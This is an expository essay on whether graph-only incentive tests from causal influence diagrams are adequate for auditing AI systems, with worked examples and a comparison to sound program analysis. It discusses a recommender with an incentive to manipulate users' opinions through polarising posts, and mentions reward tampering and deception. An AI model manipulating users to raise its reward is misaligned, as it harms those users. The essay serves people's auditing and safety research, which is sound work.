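# Are Conservative Graph-Only Incentive Tests Adequate for Auditing AI Systems?

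## What graph-only incentive tests check and what they prove

A graph-only incentive test uses only a diagram of an AI system's situation to work out what the system could have reason to use or influence. Arrows in the diagram show which facts reach the system, what its outputs change, and what its reward depends on. The test follows these arrows to flag the variables on which the system could have an incentive, and it clears the rest. Roughly, a system has an incentive on a variable when the behaviour that earns the most reward depends on that variable, and the exact definitions spell out several ways in which it can. The term "incentive" here implies nothing about what the system feels or wants.

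A graph-only test is useful to auditors because they often know a system's structure much better than the numbers behind it. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) point out that the exact relationships between variables are often unknown, while anyone can draw or guess the rough structure with some confidence. Developers also choose a system's inputs and objective, so part of the diagram follows from the design. But because the test ignores the numbers, it also flags incentives that the actual system lacks. Whether it is still adequate for an audit depends first on what a flag or a clear result proves.

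Decision analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for an objective. Researchers still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formulates its whole problem with them, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) lists applications that include reward tampering (a system altering its own reward function), deception and manipulation.

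### The diagram and the models that fit it

The standard example, from Everitt and colleagues, is a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. Its designers want it to recommend posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that manipulate the user into clicking more predictably.

A causal influence diagram of this system has three kinds of node. The decision is which posts to show, and the reward (called "utility" in the literature) is clicks. The other three nodes are ordinary variables: the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions that the system can consult, and the user's opinions after reading the posts, which the paper calls influenced opinions. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop. The original opinions affect both the model and the influenced opinions. The posts affect the influenced opinions and the clicks, and the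 influenced opinions also affect the clicks. An arrow into the decision means the system can see that variable before it chooses. Here the only such arrow comes from the model of the user's opinions.

The graph doesn't specify how strongly one variable affects another. That requires a compatible model, which is any full set of functions and probabilities that fits the graph. The model gives each variable a finite range of values, a function that computes the variable from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and some private noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. The same graph can fit a model in which opinions swing wildly with every post and one in which they barely move.

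The decision node is the only node without a function of its own. A policy is a rule that determines its value, taking whatever the system can see and returning a choice, possibly at random. An optimal policy maximizes expected total reward in the given model, and there may be more than one. The 2021 theorems cover only diagrams with a single decision, but these can represent supervised learning, and also reinforcement learning if one treats the choice of the whole policy as the decision.

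### Blocked paths

Some of the tests use d-separation, a criterion from the theory of causal graphs, to tell from the graph whether knowing one variable could be informative about another. A path is any route from node to node along the arrows, in either direction. Information can flow along a path unless something blocks it. Whether a path is blocked depends on what the observer already knows, and there are three local patterns to check.

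- In a chain, A → B → C, information flows until B is known. Everitt and colleagues use a fitness tracker in their 2019 paper: physical activity drives the step count, and the step count alone drives an estimate of walking distance. To someone who has the step count, the distance estimate adds nothing about physical activity.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also flows until B is known. Physical activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, so the step count is a clue to fitness, but it stops being one for anybody who can measure the activity directly.
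- In a collider, A → B ← C, the rule reverses. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. They are unrelated until someone hears the alarm, or hears of something downstream of it such as a call from the security company. After that, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

One blocked pattern is enough to block the path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are d-separated and therefore independent in every compatible model. If any path is open, they are dependent in at least one compatible model. This asymmetry between "every" and "at least one" also applies to the incentive tests. The check runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

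### Four incentives and their graph tests

Everitt and colleagues study four kinds of incentive. Each has a definition based on a full model and a test based only on the graph.

**Value of information.** A variable has value of information if seeing it before deciding would strictly increase the best expected reward the system can attain. This applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, since the system cannot see the consequences of a choice before making it. The test adds an arrow from the variable to the decision if there isn't one already, and treats the decision and everything else the system sees as known. It flags the variable if an open path still connects it to some reward that the decision can affect. In the recommender, the test flags the user's original opinions because they affect clicks through the influenced opinions, and neither the posts nor the system's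 model of the user blocks that path. This is plausible because the true opinions could be more useful than a model of them.

A policy responds to a variable if forcing the variable to some other value would, in some circumstances, change the decision. There is a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds. The test first deletes each arrow into the decision that comes from an observation that fails the value-of-information test. The trimmed graph is called the minimal reduction. The test then flags every variable from which a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, still reaches the decision. In the recommender example, it flags the model of the user's opinions and the original opinions behind it. The designers would welcome both, since they asked for posts adapted to the user. A flag does not necessarily indicate a problem, and with a shutdown button, a response incentive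 is desirable.

The paper's other example, a university's system for predicting applicants' grades, shows that a variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. The system sees each applicant's gender and high school. By assumption, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender affects neither. The test clears gender because it carries no useful information about grades. It flags a response incentive on race because race affects the prediction through the school. But race has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the system knows the school. If the system can't see the school, the response incentive on race disappears, and race is instead flagged for value of information, since a system with access to it could predict better. In either design, an auditor who ran only one of the two tests would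 miss the other test's result.

**Value of control.** A variable has value of control if the system could raise its maximum expected reward by replacing the function that sets the variable with another function of the same inputs. The test flags a variable if a directed path leads from it to a reward in the trimmed graph. In the recommender, it flags every node except the decision, including the user's original opinions, which the posts cannot change.

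That definition is too broad for predicting behaviour. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which by this definition always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot cause it.

**Instrumental control incentive.** This is the notion that matters most for manipulation, and it repairs the problem by counting only the influence that the system really has. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the system's decision affects its reward by way of that variable, under every optimal policy. The definition makes "by way of" precise with a nested hypothetical. Write X for the variable, and X_d for the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. Let U be the reward, and U(X_d) the reward if X alone took that value while everything else followed from the decision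 the system really made. Then the system has the incentive, in a situation where it sees o, if for every optimal policy some alternative d gives

E[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E[ U | o ].

For the recommender, U(X_d) is the number of clicks from a user who saw the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that other posts would have produced. If that number differs on average from the actual clicks, the system's influence on opinion affects its reward.

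The definition leaves out side effects. Suppose every optimal policy shifts a variable in a particular direction, but the variable has no influence on the reward. Then there is no instrumental control incentive on it, however large or harmful the shift. When the test finds no incentive, an auditor can conclude that the system has nothing to gain through the variable, but not that the system will leave it unchanged.

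The graph test is the simplest of the four and needs no trimming or blocked paths. It flags any variable that lies on a directed path from the decision to a reward. In the recommender, it flags clicks, trivially, and the influenced opinions, which lie on the path from posts to clicks. The influenced opinions are what the designers were worried about. The test doesn't flag the original opinions or the system's model of them, which had value of control, because no arrow leads from the posts back to them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

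The test also helps with redesign. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from posts through opinions to the reward, so the test no longer flags the influenced opinions. It still flags predicted clicks, so the system still has a reason to show content the user would like. The predictions must concern the original user, so the new diagram is wrong if the click model has absorbed the effect of earlier posts on opinion.

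The names vary between papers. The 2019 paper calls value of information an "observation incentive" and value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive a "control incentive".

### What a clear proves and what a flag proves

Each of the four tests has a theorem stating that the graph admits the incentive if and only if the test flags it. A graph admits an incentive when at least one compatible model has it. The "if and only if" therefore combines two claims of very different strength. The instrumental control incentive serves as the example here because the proofs of both claims are short.

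The test clears an incentive on X when no directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. In that case, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect any reward. If the decision cannot affect X, then X_d equals X for every d. If X cannot affect any reward, then changing X to X_d does not change U. Either way, U(X_d) equals U, so the incentive is absent. The argument does not use the functions or the probabilities, so it holds in every model compatible with the diagram. This half of the proof establishes soundness, meaning that the test never clears an incentive that is present, provided the diagram is right.

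The argument also does not assume that the policy is optimal. When this test clears a variable, the result therefore holds for a badly trained system as well as a perfect one, which is more than the definition requires. The soundness proof for the response-incentive test establishes less. It constructs one optimal policy that ignores the variable, which is enough because a response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond. Other optimal policies may still respond to the variable, and so may a system that falls short of the optimum. In the grade example, clearing gender shows that an optimal predictor can ignore gender, not that the predictor the university trained does.

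Suppose there is a directed path from the decision through X to a reward, so the test flags X. Carey and colleagues prove the second half of the theorem by building a compatible model that has the incentive. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. In the recommender example, posts are type 0 or type 1, opinions equal the type of post, and clicks equal the opinions. The only optimal policy is to show type 1, which earns a reward of 1. If opinions had been what type 0 would have produced, the reward would have been 0. Because these rewards differ, this model has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

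By the theorem, a flag proves only that at least one model compatible with the graph has the incentive. The proof uses a toy model in which users believe whatever they read last. A model in which the user never clicks on anything also fits the graph, and it has no incentive.

A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model that fits the diagram has it, while a system *has* the incentive only if the model that describes that system does. An auditor can therefore conclude that a system lacks an incentive if its graph does not admit it, but a graph that admits the incentive shows only that the diagram alone cannot rule it out. Everitt and colleagues keep the two terms separate in their definitions but not in their recommender example, where they find that the graph admits the incentive on influenced opinions and then reason from the premise that those opinions have it. This is harmless in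 an illustration, but an audit report that did the same would present an incentive the auditors could not rule out as one they had found.

Researchers call the second half completeness, meaning that no better graph-only test exists. If a variable gets a flag, some compatible model has the incentive, so any rule that cleared the variable from the arrows alone would be wrong about that model. The flag may still be false of the system in question. Completeness was difficult to prove for value of information, because an open path shows only that the reward may be statistically related to a variable. The proof must also show that knowing the variable could raise the expected reward. Everitt and colleagues found an error in an earlier attempt and supplied what they describe as the first correct proof. Because the test is complete, reducing false flags requires more information about the system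 than the graph contains.

The same limit applies to the size of an incentive. Everitt and colleagues say that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives. A test flags an incentive worth a thousandth of a click in the same way as one worth half of all clicks.

### Several agents

Many systems worth auditing involve more than one decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to that case. A multi-agent influence diagram has the same three kinds of node, but each decision and each reward belongs to a particular agent. An agent's best choice may depend on how another agent behaves, and the graph can show where such dependence is possible.

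In their example, Alice wants an ocean view from the patio she may build, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden blocks it. She considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot see whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Whether poisoning is worthwhile for Alice depends on how likely Bob is to call the doctor when the tree looks ill, so she needs to know his decision rule, that is, what he would do in each situation he might face. Bob does not need to know hers, because he sees the state of the tree, and given that state, its chance of dying no longer depends on what Alice did.

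Koller and Milch call this dependence strategic reliance. Decision A relies on decision B if some rule for A is optimal under one set of rules for all the other decisions, but stops being optimal when only the rule for B changes. Reliance can be one-way, as when Alice's poisoning decision relies on Bob's decision about the doctor but his does not rely on hers.

The graph-only test for strategic reliance is called s-reachability, and it also uses blocked paths. To check whether decision A relies on decision B, the test adds an imaginary parent to B, which represents the possibility that B's rule could have been different. It treats A and everything A's agent sees when making it as known. If an open path leads from the imaginary parent to a reward that belongs to A's agent and that A can affect, then B is s-reachable from A, and the test flags a reliance. With the imaginary parent on Bob's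 decision, an open path runs through the doctor's visit and the fate of the tree to Alice's view, so the test flags Alice's decision as relying on Bob's. If the imaginary parent is on Alice's poisoning decision instead, the path towards Bob's reward has to pass through the sickness of the tree, where it is blocked because Bob sees that the tree is sick.

An agent may need to know another agent's decision rule even when it can see that agent's action. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose automated hiring system sees whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working or lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The system should hire graduates if only hard workers go to university, and reject them if only lazy applicants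 go. It sees the same action in both cases, so it needs to know the applicants' rule to interpret that action. In the graph, the observed decision to go to university is a collider between the imaginary parent and the applicant's temperament, so the path is open and the test correctly flags that the system relies on the applicants' rule.

Koller and Milch prove multi-agent versions of the two single-agent results. If B is not s-reachable from A, then A does not rely on B, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If B is s-reachable from A, then A relies on B in some diagram with the same structure. They note that "s-reachability does not imply relevance in every MAID" (their abbreviation for the multi-agent diagrams), because one can choose the probabilities and rewards so that one rule's influence on another never appears. They also note that, as with the single-agent tests, no purely graphical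 criterion can be more precise.

Koller and Milch designed s-reachability to compute the equilibria of large games faster, by splitting a game into parts that do not rely on each other. A false flag there adds some computing time but leaves the answer correct. An auditor who borrows the test treats its flags as findings, which nobody designed them to be. As with the recommender, a graph that admits strategic relevance differs from a game that has it, but the wording of later papers can hide this unless the reader checks the definitions. Hammond and colleagues state that s-reachability holds "if and only if" there is strategic relevance, which can be true only if "relevant" means relevant under some choice of the numbers. Koller and Milch originally defined relevance for a particular game with its numbers filled in.

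Koller and Milch left for future work situations where the available choices and information depend on what has already happened. They suggested borrowing context-specific independence, an idea from work on probabilistic networks, to handle them. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1996) defines this as the case where two variables are unrelated when a third takes certain values, though related otherwise. An arrow that carries no influence in such a context is a vacuous edge, and it looks like any other arrow in an ordinary diagram.

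## How a graph test flags incentives a system does not have

A graph test over-reports when it flags an incentive that the actual system does not have. One cause is vacuous edges, which are arrows that carry no influence. Over-reports also arise when every arrow carries influence but the influence never changes which choice is best. When a system makes several decisions in a row, researchers have proved that a graph test is as tight as possible only for some incentives and some classes of graph. Two examples with invented numbers show how much depends on quantities that the graph leaves out.

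### A recommender with two sources of reward

Suppose the company behind the recommender wants to stop rewarding it for manipulation. It adopts the redesign that Everitt and colleagues propose, which rewards predicted clicks instead of real ones. The company trains the prediction model on old data and then freezes it. But with probability q, the reward for a post still comes from real clicks, and otherwise it comes from the frozen model. The recommender picks the post without seeing which will apply.

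Posts are either calm or polarising. The user's opinion becomes heated with probability 0.1 after a calm post and 0.6 after a polarising one. Real clicks average 0.30 per post, plus 0.40 if the opinion is heated and minus 0.05 if the post is polarising. The frozen model predicts 0.36 clicks for a calm post and 0.33 for a polarising one.

In the diagram, arrows run from the post to the opinion, from the opinion to the reward, and directly from the post to the reward. A fourth arrow runs to the reward from a node for its source (real clicks or the frozen model). The test for an instrumental control incentive flags the opinion because it lies on a directed path from the post to the reward. The graph does not include q, so the test flags the opinion for every value of q, including 0.

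The expected rewards do depend on q:

- calm post: q × (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.1) + (1 − q) × 0.36 = 0.36 − 0.02q
- polarising post: q × (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.6 − 0.05) + (1 − q) × 0.33 = 0.33 + 0.16q

We can measure how much of this effect runs through opinion by keeping the post fixed and giving the user the opinion that the other post would have produced. The chance of a heated opinion then changes by 0.5. A heated opinion raises expected real clicks by 0.40, and real clicks count with probability q, so the expected reward changes by 0.5 × 0.40 × q = 0.20q. The formal incentive exists whenever this change is not zero.

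| q | Reward, calm post | Reward, polarising post | Effect through opinion | Best post | Graph test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0 | calm | flag |
| 0.1 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.020 | calm | flag |
| 0.3 | 0.354 | 0.378 | 0.060 | polarising | flag |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.490 | 0.200 | polarising | flag |

When q = 0, the reward always comes from the frozen model, so opinion doesn't affect the reward and there is no incentive. The graph test still flags one because the diagram has an arrow from opinion to reward, and this is an over-report in the strict sense. An auditor who knew that q was 0 would leave the arrow out, but an auditor who can't find out what q is, or who wants one diagram to cover every setting of q, has to keep it.

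For q between 0 and 1/6, the flag is correct by definition, because the recommender's influence on opinion does affect its reward. Calm posts are still optimal, however. At q = 0.1, the extra heat from a polarising post adds 0.020 to the reward, but the frozen model's lower prediction and the small penalty in real clicks together subtract 0.032. An auditor worried that the system would stir users up would therefore see a correct flag, even though the optimal system doesn't do this.

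The two posts do equally well at q = 1/6, and above that polarising posts are optimal. At q = 0.3, polarising posts gain 0.060 through opinion and lose 0.036 directly. The flag here correctly identifies the behaviour the designers feared, but it is the same flag the test gives at q = 0.

A stricter definition of the incentive would separate these cases. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, discusses intent, which concerns why a policy is optimal. In one version, a system intends to influence a variable if losing its influence on that variable would make its optimal policy no better than some inferior policy. Under this definition, intent to influence the user's opinion begins at q = 1/6, where the optimal policy switches from calm to polarising posts. Above 1/6, there is intent because polarising posts would earn only 0.33 − 0.04q if the user's opinion stayed as a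 calm post would have left it, which is less than calm posts earn. Below 1/6, there is no intent because giving readers of calm posts the opinions that polarising posts would have produced only raises the reward.

But Carey proves that the complete graph test for intent is the same path test as before, and it flags opinion for every q. A definition that tracks behaviour more closely does not reduce the number of flags if the test uses only the arrows.

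The incentive also depends on what the recommender can observe. If it could observe the source of its reward before choosing, it would show polarising posts whenever the reward came from real clicks and calm posts whenever it came from the frozen model. At q = 0.1, it would show polarising posts a tenth of the time instead of never. It would have the incentive in one situation but not the other, yet the path test gives the same result for both.

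### Two pricing agents

In the second constructed example, two pricing agents, A and B, each set a high or a low price at the same moment. Both prices affect both agents' profits, so the diagram has arrows from each decision to each reward. A's profits depend on the kind of market:

| A's price, B's price | Contract | Coordination market | Undercutting market |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | 6 | 5 | 5 |
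| low, high | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| high, low | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| low, low | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The s-reachability test checks whether A's decision relies on B's by looking for an unblocked path from an imaginary parent of B's price to A's profit. The path through B's price is unblocked because A cannot see that price, so the test flags reliance in all three markets.

Only the coordination market has this incentive. There, A does best by matching B's price. If B's price is high, A earns 5 with a high price and 4 with a low one. If B's price is low, A earns 2 with a low price and 1 with a high one. A therefore needs some idea of B's rule to choose well.

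Under the contract, A earns 6 from a high price and 4 from a low one whatever B does, so the arrow from B's price to A's profit is vacuous, as in the recommender at q = 0. Koller and Milch draw two simultaneous games. In the first, both decisions affect both payoffs, and each decision relies on the other. In the second, one agent's payoff does not depend on what its opponent does, so the graph omits that arrow and the test finds that the agent's decision does not rely on its opponent's. An auditor who knew about the contract could also omit the arrow, unless the same diagram had to cover all three markets.

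Context-specific independence cannot correct the graph of the undercutting market. B's price changes A's profit by 4 at either of A's prices, more than A's own price does, so the arrow carries influence in every context and there is no vacuous edge to delete. The flag is still false, because a low price earns A 2 more than a high one whether B's price is high or low. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. B's rule greatly affects how much A earns but not which price A should choose, and seeing this requires the payoffs as well as the graph.

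This flag is false only in the single-round game. In a two-round version of the undercutting market, B opens high and sees A's first price before setting its second. If B copies A's first price, A earns 12 by opening high (5, then 7 by undercutting in the second round) and 10 by opening low (7, then 3). If B stays high regardless, A earns 14 by opening low and still earns 12 by opening high. A's best opening price therefore depends on B's second-round rule, so an auditor who dismissed the flag after studying one round would be wrong to dismiss it for the two-round game.

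### How often a flag is false

When Carey wrote, nobody had established how often a flagged incentive is actually present. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble a known result about d-separation, which is that an open path almost always comes with a real statistical dependence. This holds because the dependence disappears only if the numbers cancel exactly, which almost never happens when they are drawn at random.

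The constructed examples suggest that an argument like this could work for some incentives but not for others. In the recommender, the effect through opinion is the product of the effect of posts on opinion, the effect of opinion on clicks, and q, so it is zero only if one of these is exactly zero. Numbers chosen at random wouldn't be exactly zero, but an engineer who freezes a click model sets one of them to zero on purpose. So for instrumental control incentives, flags that are false by definition should come mostly from deliberate design, and the more common problem is a flag for an effect too small to matter.

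A false flag for strategic reliance, by contrast, does not depend on a coincidence. In the undercutting market, a low price would still be dominant for A even if each of A's payoffs shifted up or down by a little less than 1. If A's four payoffs were drawn independently from one continuous distribution, A's best price would be the same against both of B's prices half the time, so half of the flags for A's reliance would be false. Real payoffs are not random draws, so this is not an estimate for real markets, but it shows that false flags of this kind can be common.

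The difference comes from the definitions. An instrumental control incentive requires only that the reward change, whereas strategic reliance, value of information and response incentives require that the best choice change. In the recommender example, observing whether the reward comes from real clicks or the frozen model is useful because polarising posts are best for real clicks and calm posts are best for the frozen model. If the frozen model predicted 0.37 clicks for a polarising post instead of 0.33, polarising posts would be best either way, and the observation would have no value. The graph test for value of information would flag it in both cases.

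### Games that can end early

In both examples, every decision takes place. Often, though, one choice determines whether later choices happen, and a diagram with a fixed set of nodes represents this badly. In *Putting MAIDs in Context*, Crowley (2004) compares these diagrams with game trees, which have a separate branch for every sequence of moves. Crowley calls a game asymmetric if some branches of its tree stop sooner than others, or if moves at the same depth belong to different agents or offer different options. A multi-agent influence diagram always describes a symmetric game, because each node stands for one variable with the same possible values whatever has happened before.

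Crowley's main example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or passing it to the other player, for up to six moves. If player 1 stops immediately, the players get 1 and 0. If player 2 stops at the second move, they get 0 and 2. The totals grow from there, and if nobody stops, they get 5 and 4. The game tree is a line of six decisions with an exit at each. The diagram needs arrows from all six decisions to the last payoff, because that payoff depends on whether the game has already ended. Crowley counts 2⁶ = 64 rows in the table for that payoff. Only two rows contain a nonzero payoff, those in which the players passed on each of the first five moves.

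Crowley is concerned with the size of the table, but the same structure also affects incentive tests. The first five moves have 32 possible histories, and in 31 of them the sixth move has no effect. A path test raises a single flag for the sixth move's influence on the final payoff, and that flag covers all 32 histories.

Strategic reliance has a similar problem. The test flags player 1's opening move as relying on each of player 2's moves (the second, fourth and sixth). These flags are correct by definition, because under some rules for the other moves, the sixth move would change the best opening. But each player does better by stopping than by passing to an opponent who will stop next. At the sixth move player 2 gets 5 by stopping and 4 by passing, at the fifth player 1 gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, and so on back to the start. If player 2 is going to stop at the second move, the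 fourth and sixth moves cannot affect player 1. The opening then relies only on the second move, and the other two flags mark dependence that does not arise under sensible play.

In another of Crowley's examples, nobody can end the game early. Contestants on an island vote each round on whom to remove. The diagram keeps a voting node for every contestant in every round, and the payoff tables ignore votes from contestants already removed. In the graph of strategic reliance, the votes in an early round rely on all the votes in later rounds, including those of a contestant the early round may have removed. The idle flags vary with how the game is played, so no single redrawing of the diagram removes them.

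Supporters of these diagrams acknowledge the weakness. Hammond and colleagues point out that a diagram never needs to be larger than the matching game tree and can be exponentially smaller, but they concede that it does not show when play stops at once on one path and continues for several moves on another. They add that trees are a more natural choice when A sometimes depends on B and B sometimes depends on A. A diagram without loops cannot contain both arrows. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in their diagrams.

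Chain event graphs, used in *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (2017), do better here because they can show that two variables are independent for some values of a third and not for others. But using them this way requires knowing which values those are.

### Systems that make several decisions

If a graph has a single decision, completeness guarantees that for every incentive the test flags, some model compatible with the graph has that incentive. With several decisions, whether this guarantee holds depends on the incentive and the graph.

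An incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at another. Carey gives the example of a combination lock with two dials, where the code is 9, 9 and the system earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock. If the first dial is at 9, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the second, because the reward depends on it. If the first dial is at 8, the lock stays shut regardless, so there is no incentive. The thesis therefore defines four versions of each incentive, based on whether it must hold under all policies at the other decisions or at least one, and whether those policies must be optimal or can be arbitrary.

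An auditor can still use the single-decision tests for response incentives and instrumental control incentives by turning every decision except one into an ordinary variable and running the test on the resulting graph. Carey proves that a clear result rules out all four versions. The proof works because an ordinary variable may have any function, including any policy that the decision it replaces might follow.

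This generality also makes the test flag incentives that a system does not have. Suppose Carey's lock also gave a separate reward of 2 for leaving the first dial at 8. Every optimal policy would then leave it there, and the second dial would never affect the reward. The test would still flag the second dial, because some policy would have set the first dial to 9. That flag is correct for the weakest version of the incentive, but a system that acts optimally at both dials does not have the incentive.

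A stronger result holds for value of information. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first completeness theorem for graphs with several decisions. Their test applies the single-decision check to the observations at every decision and deletes an observation's arrow into a decision if it fails there. Deleting one arrow can block paths elsewhere, so the test repeats the check until no more arrows can be deleted, then flags the observations whose arrows remain. The theorem applies to soluble graphs, which are those whose decisions can be ordered so that the blocked-path check shows that none relies on the rules used at earlier ones. Systems that remember everything they have seen and done meet this condition, as do some that forget.

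The proof needed a new kind of toy model because the usual one fails when there is a second decision. Suppose a coin toss is observable at the first decision, and the same toss is observable at the second, along with a signal that the first decision can influence. The usual way to show that the coin can be valuable at the first decision is to give a reward of 1 if the final choice matches it. But the final choice can simply copy the coin observed at the second decision, so observing it at the first is unnecessary.

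van Merwijk and colleagues get around this with two hidden random bits, numbered 0 and 1. The first decision determines which bit the second gets to see. At the second decision the system must name one of the bits and state its value. It earns one point if the value is right and another if the number of the named bit matches the coin. It can be certain only about the bit it saw. To be sure of both points, the first decision must therefore have picked the bit whose number matches the coin, which it can do only by seeing the coin. The system earns 2 with that observation and at most 1.75 on average without it.

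This determines whether the graph admits value of information, but few real products reward identifying a hidden bit labelled with a number that matches a coin toss.

The theorem does not cover a system's memory of its own past decisions, and some flags on such memory are false in every compatible model. Suppose a system makes two decisions that both affect the reward, nothing random reaches either one, and the system can see its first decision when making the second. The test flags this memory as potentially valuable. But the system can pick the best pair of choices in advance. If the reward is for matching, for example, it can choose 1 both times without looking back. The memory has no value whatever numbers the model uses, so the false flag comes from the test's imprecision rather than from missing numbers.

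Memories of past decisions can matter, however. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a system that sees a coin toss before its first decision but sees only that first decision before its second. The reward is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The system can earn 1 by copying the coin at its first decision and then copying that decision at its second. If it could not see its first decision, it would earn 0.5 on average. The memory has value because it carries information about the coin toss, which the system cannot otherwise observe when it makes its second decision.

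The coin-and-message graph is insoluble, meaning that the system forgets something important it once knew. For such graphs, Carey, Lee and Evans study a more powerful test, due to Lee and Bareinboim, which correctly does not flag the memory in the matching example. They prove that one of the test's conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs. If that condition fails throughout such a graph and two simpler checks rule out no observations, then every observation has value in some compatible model. When they wrote, it was not known whether the test as a whole was the tightest possible. In insoluble graphs outside the proved class, a flag may mean that some compatible model has the incentive, or only that the test failed to exclude an incentive that no compatible model has, and the auditor has no general way to tell which.

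van Merwijk and colleagues left the other incentives, and graphs with several agents, to later work. The second gap adds false flags of its own, since an auditor who applies a single-agent test has to treat every other agent as part of the environment. Carey notes that an assumption of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to the rest, would limit how that part of the environment can behave and should rule out some incentives that a single-agent test cannot. Suppose, for example, that pricing agent B sees A's price before setting its own, but B's profit depends on its own price alone. B then gains nothing by responding to A, so it has no reason to let A's price sway it. A single-agent test on A still finds a path from A's price through B's price to A's profit, and it flags B's price as something A may have an incentive to influence.

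## The case that over-reporting is the safe direction

An auditor can tolerate false flags more easily than missed incentives. Someone examines a flagged variable and may discover that the flag is false. If the test wrongly clears a variable, nobody looks further, and the incentive may go unnoticed until the system does harm. On this view, a graph-only test errs in the safer direction, because all of its mistakes are false flags as long as the diagram is correct.

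Nobody who works on incentive tests seems to have argued in print that over-reporting is the safe direction. Everitt and colleagues call their reliance on structure alone "both a strength and a weakness", and Carey lists it as a limitation that the tests give a definite answer in only one direction. The case has to draw on the theorems and on program analysis, where engineers have long accepted false alarms in exchange for guarantees and have published the results.

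### Why a program checker has to make mistakes

Program analysis is the attempt to work out what a program can do from its text, without running it. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can do this perfectly. If the outputs of some programs have a property, such as containing the number 7, and the outputs of others lack it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its output has that property.

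Rice's theorem concerns outputs, but a short argument gives the same result for errors such as division by zero. Suppose a perfect checker for this error existed. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M in a simulator, so that M's own errors can't cause one in the new program, and then divides by zero if M finishes. The new program divides by zero exactly when M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to approximate.

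The designer of a checker can still choose how it fails. According to Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation*, it can run forever on some programs, miss some real errors, or raise alarms for errors that cannot happen. Debugging misses errors because it checks only some executions. A checker whose only failure is false alarms always finishes, and when it reports no errors, the program has none of the errors it checks for.

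A graph-only test has to err because models with and without an incentive can share the same arrows. Its designer can only choose whether the test misses the incentive in models that have it or falsely flags models that don't. Rice's theorem does not itself apply to incentive tests. A compatible model has finitely many variables and values, so a computer given all its functions and probabilities could in principle work out whether it has a given incentive.

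### Rounding outwards

Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s as a general theory of approximating programs while still guaranteeing what is proved about them. Programs usually have far too many possible runs to check one at a time, so a checker built on this theory keeps a simple description at each line that covers every state the program could be in, and possibly some that never occur. If no state in this over-approximation leads to an error, then no real run does.

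The simplest description is a range of values for each variable. Suppose a program reads a sensor value x between 0 and 10 and copies it into z. It then computes two numbers and divides by each of them:

- a = x + z + 5
- b = x − z + 1

The checker records that x and z both lie in [0, 10]. The smallest possible value of a is 0 + 0 + 5 = 5, and the largest is 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. This range excludes zero, so the checker has proved that dividing by a is safe for every sensor reading. For b, the smallest value the checker can't rule out is 0 − 10 + 1 = −9, and the largest is 10 − 0 + 1 = 11. This range includes zero, so the checker raises an alarm.

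This alarm is false because z is a copy of x, so b is always 1. The two ranges record the limits on x and z but not the fact that they are equal. A checker that also tracked relations between variables would not raise the alarm. Automatically generated programs do copy a variable and then subtract the copy from the original, as Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) note in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, so the code is less contrived than it looks.

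A graph-only incentive test over-approximates in a similar way, but over models instead of values. If the diagram is right, the models compatible with it include the actual system's model, along with others. One of those others may cause a flag, just as values that b never takes caused the alarm on b.

### Astrée on flight-control software

Astrée is a sound checker that looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero, numbers too large for their type, and reads beyond the end of an array. A group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building it in November 2001.

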